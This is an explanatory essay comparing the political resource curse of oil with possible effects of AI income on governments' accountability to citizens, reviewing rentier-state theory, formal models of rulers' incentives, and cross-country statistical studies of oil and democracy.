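# Oil rents and AI rents: where the resource-curse comparison holds and where it fails

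## The comparison between oil income and AI income

The resource curse is the idea that oil, gas or minerals can leave a country worse off than it would have been without them. Part of the idea concerns economic growth. The other part, the political resource curse, is the claim that resource income, above all from oil, makes governments less accountable or keeps autocracies in power longer. Since 2023, several writers have applied the political part to artificial intelligence. They argue that if AI comes to do most of the work in an economy, governments will get their income from AI rather than from taxes on working people, and will have about as little reason to listen to those people as an oil monarchy has to listen to its subjects.

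Oil money and AI money are not obviously the same kind of income, though, and much of the difference turns on the word "rent".

### Rent from a barrel and rent from a model

In economics, rent is the income from an asset above the cost of keeping it in use. That cost includes a normal return on capital, roughly what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to produce, including the normal return, and sells for 70. The rent is 60 dollars. The owner would have pumped the barrel even at a price of 11 dollars, so the rent isn't needed to get the oil produced. Resource rent is the value of oil, gas or minerals minus the full cost of producing them.

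An AI service, such as a month of automated bookkeeping for a small shop, might cost 40 dollars to supply, counting chips, electricity, a share of the cost of training the model, and a normal return. It sells for 100, so the rent is again 60. Then a rival offers the same service for 45. The first company has to match the price, and its rent falls to 5. The shop keeps the other 55. The service is as useful as before, but a government that had planned to fund itself by taxing the 60 has lost most of its tax base.

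AI rent is profit from AI systems, chips or data centres above all costs and a normal return. It lasts only while scarcity or market power keeps rivals from competing it away. A chip shortage or a long research lead might hold rivals back, while an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, helps them compete. Oil rents also shrink when the price of oil drops, but a competitor cannot copy an oil field, and fields with cheap-to-produce oil are scarce.

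Rent is also hard to measure. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, repeated Alfred Marshall's caution that pure rent hardly exists, because nearly all income includes some reward for effort. This caution applies more strongly to AI than to oil. Part of what an AI company earns above its running costs repays years of research and the risk that the research would fail, and an outsider cannot easily tell that part from rent. With oil, an auditor can at least compare the price of a barrel with the cost of pumping it.

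### States that live on rent

A government that taxes wages and sales has a stake in its citizens' work. Its revenue rises when they earn more and falls when they strike, emigrate or hide their income. Since it cannot force everyone to pay, it needs most people to pay more or less willingly.

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work and spending. The Arab oil states of the 1970s and 1980s are the standard example. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue while employing no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force. He observed that their budgets had only one side, since the government promised to spend money on the population and levied almost nothing from it.

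Beblawi's own definition was stricter. It required that rent dominate the economy and come from abroad, that only a few people be involved in producing it, and that the government be its main recipient. He called the foreign origin crucial, because rent that people in one country pay to each other requires a productive domestic economy to fund it. If American businesses buy from an American AI company and Washington taxes the profit, the rent is domestic, so Beblawi would not have called the United States a rentier state however much the tax brought in. A small country that hosts data centres and sells their output abroad would fit his definition much better.

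He assumed, however, that a productive economy contains a large class of productive people. Full automation, the hypothetical state in which AI and robots can do all paid work more cheaply than people, would break that assumption. The economy could then be productive even if most of its people were what Beblawi called rentiers, who share in the output without contributing to it. So the looser definition, based only on where the revenue comes from, is more useful for AI.

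### From Iran in 1970 to the political resource curse

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European states that lent money to governments elsewhere. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments. He wrote mostly about economic development but, according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, closed by remarking that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens gains independence from them, along with the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

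Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani built on that remark in their 1987 volume *The Rentier State*. Luciani distinguished states that live off a productive domestic economy from "allocation states", which mainly hand out rents. Writers of this period reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation". Beblawi used Kuwait as an example of how rents were handed out. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market, which gave those families a reason to want the new state to last.

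The economic geographer Richard Auty first used the phrase "resource curse" in print in 1993, according to the political scientist Michael Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015). By then, the political argument already existed, but its proponents had drawn it almost entirely from the Middle East. Nearly every government there had been authoritarian since independence, with or without much oil, so the cases could not show that oil was the cause. Proponents had been slow to address this weakness.

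*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested the claim beyond the Middle East, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. He gave the name "rentier effect" to the mechanism Mahdavy and Beblawi had described, in which rents let a government tax less and spend more, and so face fewer demands for accountability. He also offered two other explanations: oil money may pay for more internal security, and oil-driven growth may fail to bring the social changes that usually promote democracy. Hundreds of studies followed, and researchers still disagree about whether the effect is real and how far it extends.

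Some of that disagreement arises because the claim has more than one version. Smith and Waldner point out that scholars have used "political resource curse" to mean that oil makes regimes less democratic, that it helps existing autocracies last longer, or that it stabilizes whatever regime is in place. A finding that oil keeps autocrats in office is little guide to what AI income would do to an established democracy, and if oil stabilizes every kind of regime, a democracy might even benefit from it.

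Ross also insisted on separating the political claim from the claim that resource-rich countries grow slowly or govern their economies badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show why. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the two countries in a passage quoted in The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (April 2025). Each country had resource rents of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Despite this difference in living standards, a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. The question about AI is the political one of whether a government that lives on AI income would still have to answer to its citizens,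 including those it treats generously.

### Who carried the comparison over to AI

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the comparison in June 2023 in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in his newsletter. He wrote that the ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and security forces to stay in power, and then has little incentive to see that the local population thrives. Ng worried that AI could make large numbers of people similarly unimportant to the economy, leading to "a dimming of human rights". He proposed making AI cheap and teaching as many people as possible to use it.

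*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives a longer treatment. It argues that states serve people tolerably well largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could end that need without anyone planning it. It uses rentier states as an existing example of what happens when a state has less need for taxpayers.

Drago and Laine followed in April 2025 with an argument centred on the comparison. In their "intelligence curse", states and companies lose the incentive to invest in people once they earn their money from AI. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version because AI would also replace the people who staff the economy, the army and the bureaucracy, and because AI does not run out.

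The three arguments rely on the oil comparison to different degrees. Kulveit and colleagues could drop the example of the rentier state and still make their argument about soldiers and courts. Drago and Laine rely on it more, and they apply the label broadly. They count Norway as a rentier state, though by their own figures it gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway is at most a partial case, since most of its revenue comes from other sources.

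Later writers have sometimes conflated the political and economic claims again. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where oil funds the government and most citizens live in abject poverty. Omanis had no way to replace their sultan, but Oman's record on child mortality is hard to reconcile with most of them living in abject poverty.

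### Living on payments from AI

The comparison matters more if AI income becomes a large part of public budgets, and there are already proposals to pay citizens out of it. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would cover companies with more than 200 million dollars in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). Sanders expects a 5 percent dividend on holdings worth 7 trillion dollars, or 350 billion a year, which is about enough for the 1,000-dollar annual cheque he proposes for every American.

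Money of this kind is windfall revenue, meaning public revenue that does not come from taxing the people the government spends it on. A household that gets 1,000 dollars on top of a salary can oppose the government that sends it without risking its whole income. A household that depends entirely on the payment is less free to do so, and most households would be in that position under full automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution is therefore not a complete answer, because if the state hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens lose their economic leverage over the state and the state gains leverage over them.

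However, a cheque that citizens receive as part-owners, under a law their representatives passed, differs from a sheikh's favour. Sanders would put the fund under a seven-person commission, whose members the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, so voters would keep some control over it through the politicians they elect. Whether that is enough depends on whether voters can still discipline politicians who no longer need their work or their taxes. Having a fund does not guarantee that they can. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) offers Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models for turning concentrated rents into public claims, but the three have very different relations between rulers and ruled. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, while Abu Dhabi is a hereditary monarchy.

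### Four points of comparison

Ownership is the most visible difference. In the Arab oil states, rents went directly to the government. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government that wants the income has to tax it, buy shares, or nationalize the companies. Beblawi thought that when a few people hold the rent, either they use their economic power to take political power or the political elite takes the rent from them. It is therefore unclear whether AI income would make the state independent of its citizens or dependent on a handful of companies.

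Oil and AI also differ in how easily production can move. An oil field stays where it is, so the government that controls it can raise its share of the income without fear that the field will leave. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares today's national AI projects with earlier struggles over oil, notes that companies present AI as something that can be "grown" in any country. If that is even partly true, an AI company can relocate more easily than an oil producer, which limits how much a government can tax it. It could also mean that many countries buy AI from abroad and collect little or none of the rent.

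The rentier effect requires rents large enough to replace ordinary taxes. According to Ross, fuel exports in the mid-1990s equalled 46 percent of GDP in Kuwait and 13 percent in Norway. These are gross values that include production costs, but they show the scale. Drago and Laine report that taxes on company profits across all industries made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. AI rents would have to grow a great deal to fund a state the way oil funded Kuwait, and they would have to last despite competitors like the one who offers the bookkeeping for 45 dollars.

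Finally, AI might reduce a ruler's dependence on staff more than oil ever did. Oil income makes a government less dependent on taxpayers, but it still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and the Gulf governments became the main employers of their own citizens. Even a totalitarian state, as Kulveit and colleagues note, needs people to run its security services, and those people can refuse an order or side with a crowd. A ruler with oil income has to keep paying them and keep them loyal. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

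## Theories of why rents weaken citizens, and what AI changes in them

Political scientists and economists have proposed several mechanisms by which oil income might weaken citizens, though in one of them oil makes democracy safer. In some, a ruler with oil neglects people, and in others the ruler pays them off. Each mechanism depends on assumptions about what the ruler wants and what citizens can withhold, and AI would change only some of those assumptions.

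### Taxes and the demands that follow them

The rentier effect has an earlier version in economic history. North and Thomas argued in 1973 that English kings who wanted to fight wars had to negotiate taxes with lords and commoners, and that this bargaining produced annual parliaments that constrained the crown (recounted in Robinson, Torvik and Verdier 2005, *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*). Spanish kings had silver from the mines of Potosí, so they had less need to make concessions to their parliament, the Cortes.

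Ross points out that the mechanism requires tax money and other money to affect politics differently. When an undemocratic government raises taxes or cuts subsidies, people often demand a say. On this account, the ruler wants the same things with or without oil, and oil just provides more money to get them. Oil money is also easy to collect. Dunning observes in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that resource rents often flow straight into the treasury, without an elaborate tax bureaucracy or much government reach into citizens' affairs.

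AI rents fit this mechanism only partly. If private companies own the AI, someone still pays tax. But the English kings negotiated with people who had money, and most of the population had little say for centuries afterwards. By the same logic, if a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would bargain with those companies. They would have considerable leverage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that the AI sector could deny a country access to critical applications, which would be equivalent to a national strike. Ordinary citizens might then be about as weak as the subjects of an oil monarchy, but their government would be much less independent than an oil monarch. A state that owned the AI systems would be closer to Kuwait.

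### Rents that make office more valuable

In other models, oil changes how much a ruler has to lose. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier describe an incumbent politician who faces an election between two periods. The government receives all resource income, which the incumbent can either pocket or spend on winning the election. Voters belong to two equal groups, one for each politician, and each politician cares about their group's income, but less than about their own.

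Promises of cash don't work in this setting, because voters know that whoever wins would rather keep the money. A government job handed out before the election works better. The worker would be worse off without it, and a politician from the worker's own group will keep the worker on, while the rival would fire them. So every jobholder has a personal reason to re-elect the incumbent. In the model, these jobs produce nothing, and the people who take them leave productive private work.

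A lasting rise in the resource price makes winning the election more valuable, so the incumbent hires more supporters. A rise expected only after the election has the same effect. If the rise ends before the election, the incumbent sells more oil now, which leaves less for the winner, and hires fewer supporters. This suggests that if politicians expect AI income to keep growing, they have a reason to entrench themselves before most of the money arrives.

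The results also hold for dictators, who need fewer supporters but gain just as much from each additional job. But the results depend heavily on institutions. According to Robinson and colleagues, a reform that forced governments to hire on merit could remove the curse altogether. In a later note under the same title, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2014) acknowledged an error in one of the original paper's utility functions and showed that a simpler model gives the same results.

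In this model, rulers overspend on their own supporters rather than neglect everyone. Automation wouldn't obviously change that, because the patronage jobs are useless to begin with. If AI destroyed private jobs, a government post would be worth even more to the person who got it, so a ruler could buy support more cheaply. That would be bad for accountability and for people outside the ruler's group. But it assumes that the ruler still needs supporters, which makes it different from a future in which the state has no use for anyone.

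The direction of the effect is even less certain in *Leader behaviour and the natural resource curse* (Caselli and Cunningham, 2009), where more rent can lead a ruler to invest more in things that help the economy grow, such as infrastructure and the rule of law, or can cause that investment to collapse. The effect can also change direction as rents grow. Caselli and Cunningham argue that the outcome depends on the "survival function", meaning how the ruler's chance of keeping power varies with the rents and with what he does with them. Higher rents make office worth more, so a ruler has more reason to promote prosperity if he expects it to keep him in office, and more reason to prevent it if he expects it to create rivals.

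### Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work

The model that comes closest to the worry about AI is in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008), where Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a leader who has to satisfy a "winning coalition", the group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. This group is large in a democracy but may be a few dozen officers in a military junta. The leader can reward it with private goods, such as contracts and luxuries, or with public goods that benefit everyone. The smaller the coalition, the cheaper private goods become compared with public goods.

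The government's revenue in the model is

R + Nrf(g)

where R is income that doesn't depend on citizens' effort, such as oil rents or foreign aid, N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each person produces given the amount g of public goods. More public goods make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. But some of them, especially a free press, open government and freedom of assembly, also help people organize a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, give the example of a woman who would gladly join a protest in a neighbouring town. If she never hears about it and has no way to get there, her willingness makes no difference.

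A leader who fears revolt can therefore provide more public goods, which would make people more content, or fewer, which would make them less able to organize. Suppressing public goods shrinks the economy, which hurts a leader who relies on taxes but does little harm to one who relies on R. In one of the numerical illustrations, leaders face a credible threat of revolt when their coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Below that range people are too disorganized to rebel, and above it they are too satisfied. Within the range, leaders with coalitions of up to 494 prefer suppression, and those with larger coalitions prefer to provide more public goods.

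Oil also makes revolt more tempting when the coalition is small, because most people get little of the money and would get much more under a broader government. The leader therefore has a stronger reason to suppress dissent and less to lose by doing so. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect resource income to have no effect on civil freedoms or the degree of democracy without a threat of revolt, and they don't expect it to reduce either in states with large coalitions even when there is a threat.

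Income such as oil rents has been called "essentially labor-free". Income from AI doesn't yet fit that description, because AI companies still need researchers, engineers and paying customers, and censorship would hinder all three. Under full automation it would, and a ruler could then close newspapers and ban meetings without losing much revenue.

AI might also shrink the winning coalition. Leaders in the model want a smaller one, but members who suspect they are about to be dropped can defect to a rival, so a purge has to be sudden. Days after becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, Saddam Hussein announced the names of 68 supposed plotters at a party meeting. Guards removed them as the names were announced, and the men who remained cheered. Twenty-two of the 68 were later executed. If AI could do the work of officers and officials, a ruler could drop them more gradually, and each group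 would have less to withhold by the time it was dropped.

### Elites who fear the vote

In Dunning's theory, oil can ease the fear of redistribution that leads the rich to resist democracy. In a very unequal country, a poor majority that wins the vote may tax the rich heavily or take their property.

Suppose a democratic majority wants to spend 100. Without oil, the wealthy pay all of it. If the state has 80 in oil rents, they pay only 20, which they may prefer to the losses and danger of a coup. In a more equal country, the rich had less to fear from redistribution even without oil, so the usual effect dominates and elites resist democracy because they don't want to share control of the oil money. Dunning therefore expects oil to hinder democracy where inequality is low and to help it where inequality is high. According to Ross, Dunning uses this to explain why oil favoured democracy in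 Latin America but worked against it elsewhere.

The example depends on who owns the rent. If the 80 is the profit of AI companies that the wealthy own, taxing it means taxing them, and they again pay the full 100. AI that enriched a small group of owners would increase inequality and give those owners more to fear from elections. Dunning's hopeful case requires the public to own the rents and the elite to hold its wealth in something else.

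### Whether a ruler pays for a school

It is easier to compare these mechanisms on a single decision. Here is an illustrative condition, with invented numbers, for when a ruler funds a school:

m(tY − c) + S > 0

The school costs c. Y is the output its pupils will add over their working lives, at today's value, and the ruler taxes that output at rate t. The treasury's profit or loss is therefore tY − c. The value of extra money to the ruler is m, and S is the political gain or loss from having the school.

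Let the school cost 100.

| Case | Tax rate t | Added output Y | Added tax tY | Treasury's gain tY − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that lives on taxes | 40% | 300 | 120 | +20 |
| Oil state that has cut taxes | 10% | 300 | 30 | −70 |
| Full automation, same tax rate as at first | 40% | 50 | 20 | −80 |

The two losses are nearly the same size, but they have different causes. The oil state has people who would be productive if they went to school, and it has chosen not to tax them. If the oil ran out, it could raise the tax rate again, and the school would pay for itself at any rate above a third. Under full automation, schooling adds so little output that even a tax of 100 percent would bring in only 50 against a cost of 100.

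Oil money alone does not make the school a bad investment, because a ruler with a full treasury still gains 20 from it at the 40 percent tax rate. Likewise, in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equation, R does not depend on how many public goods the ruler provides, so it cancels out when the ruler compares the extra tax with the extra cost. The school becomes a bad investment only if t falls or S is negative.

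But oil can lower m, because a ruler who is already rich cares less about another 20. Suppose m falls from 1 to 0.2, and the ruler also expects educated people to cause trouble, so that S is −10. With m at 1, the total is 20 − 10 = 10, and the ruler builds the school. With m at 0.2, the total is 4 − 10 = −6, and the ruler doesn't build it, because the extra income now matters less than avoiding the trouble.

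A low m also makes a ruler more willing to spend on citizens. At the 10 percent tax rate, the treasury loses 70 on the school. With m at 1, the ruler builds it only if the political benefit is above 70, but with m at 0.2, the benefit only has to be above 14. This is a simple way to understand a ruler like the sultan of Oman, who had plenty of money and some political reason to spend it on his people. The same would hold for a state that AI had made very rich. With m at 0.2, a political benefit of just over 16 would outweigh the loss of 80.

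Most of the theories are about S. Patronage raises S if the teaching jobs go to the ruler's supporters. Fear of revolt can make S positive or negative, depending on whether the school calms people down or helps them organize. Dunning's mechanism makes S less negative, since elites who fear redistribution less have less reason to oppose schooling for the poor. The rentier effect mainly lowers t, but for a political reason, since the ruler gives up revenue to face fewer demands.

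The AI case depends on some strong assumptions. It keeps the cost of a school at 100, but AI might make teaching cheaper, and a school that cost less than 20 would still pay for itself. Short of full automation, AI could make educated people more productive. If it raised Y to 500, the treasury's gain would be 100, five times as large as before. So the argument about schools applies to AI that replaces skilled people, while AI that helps them can increase the treasury's gain from schooling.

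But it could start to matter before full automation, because a child who enters school now won't pay much tax for twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect, "anticipatory disinvestment," in which companies and individuals stop building skills they expect machines to take over. Carvalho worries that people who compete with AI may learn less and have fewer successful people to learn from, which would lower Y further.

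### Drago and Laine's argument

The two parts of the school condition correspond closely to the two reasons Drago and Laine give in The Intelligence Curse for why powerful actors care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power. These actors include companies and bureaucracies as well as states, so the argument is broader than the theories about oil.

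In this account, companies stop hiring people for a job once AI can do it better and more cheaply. As wages disappear, so do the taxes on wages, and governments turn to taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Spending on education and other public services then no longer raises revenue. Governments also compete with each other, and one that taxed its AI industry to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind those that put the money back into AI.

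Drago and Laine use teachers to answer the claim that certain jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Parents may well go on preferring a human teacher, but they would have no wages to pay for one, and the state would have lost its reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine go too far when they write that rentier states have no incentive to invest in their people because they can get money from the ground. A ruler who wants money would still gain from a school that returns 120 for every 100 spent, however much oil the state has. Something else has to explain the neglect, such as a fear of what taxed and educated people would demand. The argument is stronger for AI, because full automation would eliminate the return on the school even if rulers had no such fear.

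Drago and Laine have three reasons for expecting the AI version of the resource curse to be worse. The first is that AI keeps improving. Oil companies need workers to extract and move the oil, and AI might also leave people with manual work for a while, but better robots would take that too. In the school condition, Y would keep shrinking. This argument applies only to people's usefulness, though. Progress by rivals can also destroy the rents of whichever company or country was ahead.

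Drago and Laine's second reason is that AI does not run out. An oil state that expects its wells to dry up, or demand to fall, has to prepare its people for other work. Drago and Laine cite Saudi Arabia, which tried to reform its treatment of women while it was moving away from oil. A government with AI would have no such deadline. The patronage model partly supports this, since a lasting boom makes incumbents spend more on keeping power, while a temporary one makes them spend less. But although the technology is permanent, a particular government's income from it could still disappear if production moved abroad or prices collapsed.

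The third reason, replacing staff, differs most from oil. If AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler would lose a reason to fund schools, since the state would no longer need trained clerks, and a reason to fear the people who staff the state. Both parts of the condition would get worse at once. This reason also depends on the least familiar assumption, that a ruler could trust machines to run a government and keep order.

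Carvalho reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. He argues that once elites no longer depend on workers, they have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, a very bad outcome that he considers worth planning for but doesn't call likely, while Drago and Laine treat it as the default outcome.

### The tax channel in *Gradual Disempowerment*

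Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires a less calculating ruler, since it holds that governments serve people largely because they need them. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy after about two generations.

Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems did much of the work and innovation, labour's share would fall and a growing part of tax revenue would come from AI profits. The government would then depend less on skilled citizens and more on whatever keeps AI profitable, and protecting this new source of revenue would be part of a finance minister's job.

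Today, a government that restricts its citizens' freedom can expect to lose revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as citizens contribute less, the state loses less by rolling back their power or ignoring what voters need. Elections might continue throughout. The main difference from the theories about oil, most of which explain why autocrats survive, is that the tax channel is supposed to weaken countries that are already democratic.

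However, this argument shows only that repression would become easier. Many governments could already restrict their citizens' freedoms with little difficulty but don't. For repression to follow, someone must also want it, or competition must punish governments that hold back.

### Votes, motives and doubts about oil

Voters can keep S high even when the treasury loses money on them. Governments spend a great deal on pensioners, who pay little in income tax, and politicians who threaten pensions tend to lose support. In the example, with m at 1, a political benefit of more than 80 keeps the school open, and the benefit is larger than that for a politician who would lose the next election by closing it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model supports this objection, since its leaders spend their free revenue mostly on public goods when they need large coalitions.

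The reply is that S is not fixed. Votes count because armies, courts and officials enforce the result, and because people would stop working if a government ignored an election. Full automation could weaken both protections. Pensioners are also an imperfect precedent, because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who can support them by striking or refusing to pay taxes. But even if democracy had fewer defences, it could last a long time if no one attacked it. Drago and Laine themselves see strong democratic institutions as a way out, and think that autocracies with AI that replaces workers would succumb.

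People also act from motives other than revenue and power. Officials may believe in public education, and voters may care about strangers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they argue that incentives win in the long run because states compete. They take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron could arm a large part of the population, so power spread out again. States that kept an outdated arrangement lost to states that had abandoned it.

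That explains how good intentions could fail, but the process took centuries and worked through war. A rich country with secure borders could pay for unprofitable schools for a very long time. How much the spending weakened the country would depend on the schools' share of the economy, which would be much smaller if AI made the economy many times larger.

Some readers reject the standard account of the resource curse. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Drago and Laine use as contrasting examples, differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effects of oil. Ross describes a minority of researchers with a more technical version of this doubt, who argue that whatever made some countries autocratic also explains the apparent effect of oil. If they are right, the case for an AI curse loses its best precedent. A fall in people's productivity would make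 schools less profitable whether or not oil ever harmed a democracy. But the case would then rest on incentives alone, and the same kind of argument would have failed for oil.

### What theory leaves open

In these theories, independent income gives a ruler more room for choice. Their predictions about how the ruler will use it differ because they rest on different assumptions about threats and supporters. Robinson's incumbents hire people, while Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's autocrats may silence them. Which of these a government with AI income would resemble depends on how S behaves when citizens still have votes but no longer have work. No state has been in that position, and more algebra won't show what would happen.

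None of these models gives a general figure for how large rents must be before a government stops needing taxpayers, or shows how quickly an established democracy would change after that point, if it changed at all. For oil, at least, researchers can check some of the predictions by comparing many governments with very different amounts of rent.

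## Cross-country statistics on oil and political regimes

Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy, according to Ross's 2015 review. Spain, Portugal and the Dominican Republic, which became democratic early and stayed that way, had little or no oil. The rentier effect predicts roughly this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that oil caused it, because countries like Saudi Arabia and Portugal differ in many ways besides oil.

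### Comparing a country with its own past

Many researchers try to get around this problem with country fixed effects, meaning they compare each country with its own average over the years instead of with other countries. Traits that don't change, such as a country's geography or colonial history, then no longer distort the result. Year fixed effects do the same for events that affect every country at once, such as a worldwide turn towards democracy.

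Suppose a monarchy scores 10 out of 100 for democracy and a republic scores 60. The monarchy then finds oil. Twenty years later it scores 20, and the republic, which has no oil, scores 90. A researcher who compared only the later scores would attribute the whole 70-point gap to oil, although 50 points of it existed before the discovery. Looking only at the monarchy, the researcher would conclude that oil raised its score by 10 points. A researcher who used country and year fixed effects would compare the monarchy's 10-point gain with the republic's 30-point gain, and conclude that the monarchy's score was 20 points lower than it would have been without oil. That is correct only if the monarchy would also have gained 30 points without oil.

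The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used both kinds of fixed effects in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), an influential challenge to the political resource curse. They covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and measured democracy with the Polity score, which ranges from hereditary monarchy at the bottom to consolidated democracy at the top. Higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They also separately examined each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight of them, moved together in 19, and showed no clear relation in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that the long-run data contained no sign of a curse.

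### The break around 1980

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and did find a resource curse, but only from about 1980. They objected that the country-by-country comparison had no control group. Countries that relied on oil did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further toward democracy.

Andersen and Ross also pointed out that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's political effects. No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860. In 1949 only four countries produced more than 100 dollars' worth per person, in 2007 prices, and by 2006 the number had risen to 49. They compared how often countries became democratic in two more recent periods, using two thresholds for counting a country as an oil producer.

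| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income below 100 dollars per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above 100 dollars per person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Oil income below 500 dollars per person | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Oil income above 500 dollars per person | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to how often countries became democratic. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democratic at a rate of 3.70 percent a year, compared with 1.56 percent for oil producers, or 0.74 percent if only those above 500 dollars count as producers. At these rates, the chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, the length of the later period, is 56 percent for a country without much oil, 29 percent for an oil producer, and 15 percent for a producer above 500 dollars.

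At the lower threshold, the gap opened because countries without much oil started to democratize faster, while oil producers continued at about their old pace. So oil seems to have kept many autocracies out of a worldwide wave of democratization, rather than making them more autocratic than before.

These are raw rates, but the break also appears with country and year fixed effects. Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's own regression differ before and after a chosen year. The effect was negative in the later period, and clearly so with a break in 1982 or later, but it was not large. In the version they considered more plausible, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. This sensitivity to the break year is a concern.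 Andersen and Ross think that even the larger figure is too low, because the regression averages autocracies, where they expect oil to matter, with democracies, where they don't.

They attribute the break to the nationalizations of the 1970s, which moved oil rents from foreign companies to governments, but admit they cannot prove this without better data on when each government took control. Oil prices also jumped in 1973 and again at the end of the decade, so governments would have had more oil money even if their contracts had not changed.

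Some of the disagreement with Haber and Menaldo is about timing. Several studies test whether a rise in oil income is soon followed by a fall in democracy, and find that it isn't. Ross argues that this is compatible with a curse that depends on how much oil money a country has over many years. Most oil states have funds that smooth out good and bad years, and a ruler needs time to build a system for handing out the money. If AI rents worked the same way, a few years of booming AI revenue without political damage would be weak evidence that those rents were politically harmless.

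### Countries missing from the data

Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most researchers drop any country and year for which a number is missing. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall showed that Haber and Menaldo's regression had for this reason left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never democratized. A curse would be easiest to see in those countries.

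Lall used multiple imputation, which estimates each missing number many times from the rest of the data, repeats the analysis on every completed dataset, and combines the results to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. With the gaps filled, Haber and Menaldo's positive association between oil and democracy disappeared, and the negative association after 1980 became stronger.

When Lall applied the same method to Ross's 2001 study, which had started the statistical debate, his estimate of oil's effect in the basic model was less than a quarter of the original. Once he accounted for regions such as the Middle East, he could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The missing cases were mostly autocracies with little or no oil, so leaving them out had exaggerated the link between oil and autocracy. Imputation weakened one famous result in favour of the curse and one against it, so Lall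 is unlikely to have picked the method to suit a conclusion. His method does assume that the available data are a good guide to the missing data, which may not hold when a government hides its accounts because of what is in them.

Averaging many studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a flaw that nearly all of them share. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss, although it varied considerably between regions and institutional settings. But 27 of those 29 studies share the flaw of dropping incomplete cases, as Lall points out.

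Ross argues that autocracy mostly reduces oil production, because companies avoid drilling in badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as the developing world. If oil had no political effect, we would therefore expect less of it in autocracies than in democracies.

The political scientist Kristopher Ramsay addressed the problem more directly in 2011 by using natural disasters elsewhere in the world, which can change the oil price but are unrelated to politics in the country being studied. In 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002, increases in oil income from these price changes were associated with less democracy, and the result held up in Lall's reanalysis. Haber and Menaldo objected that the largest exporters adjust their production when prices jump, so the result may reflect something particular to those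 countries.

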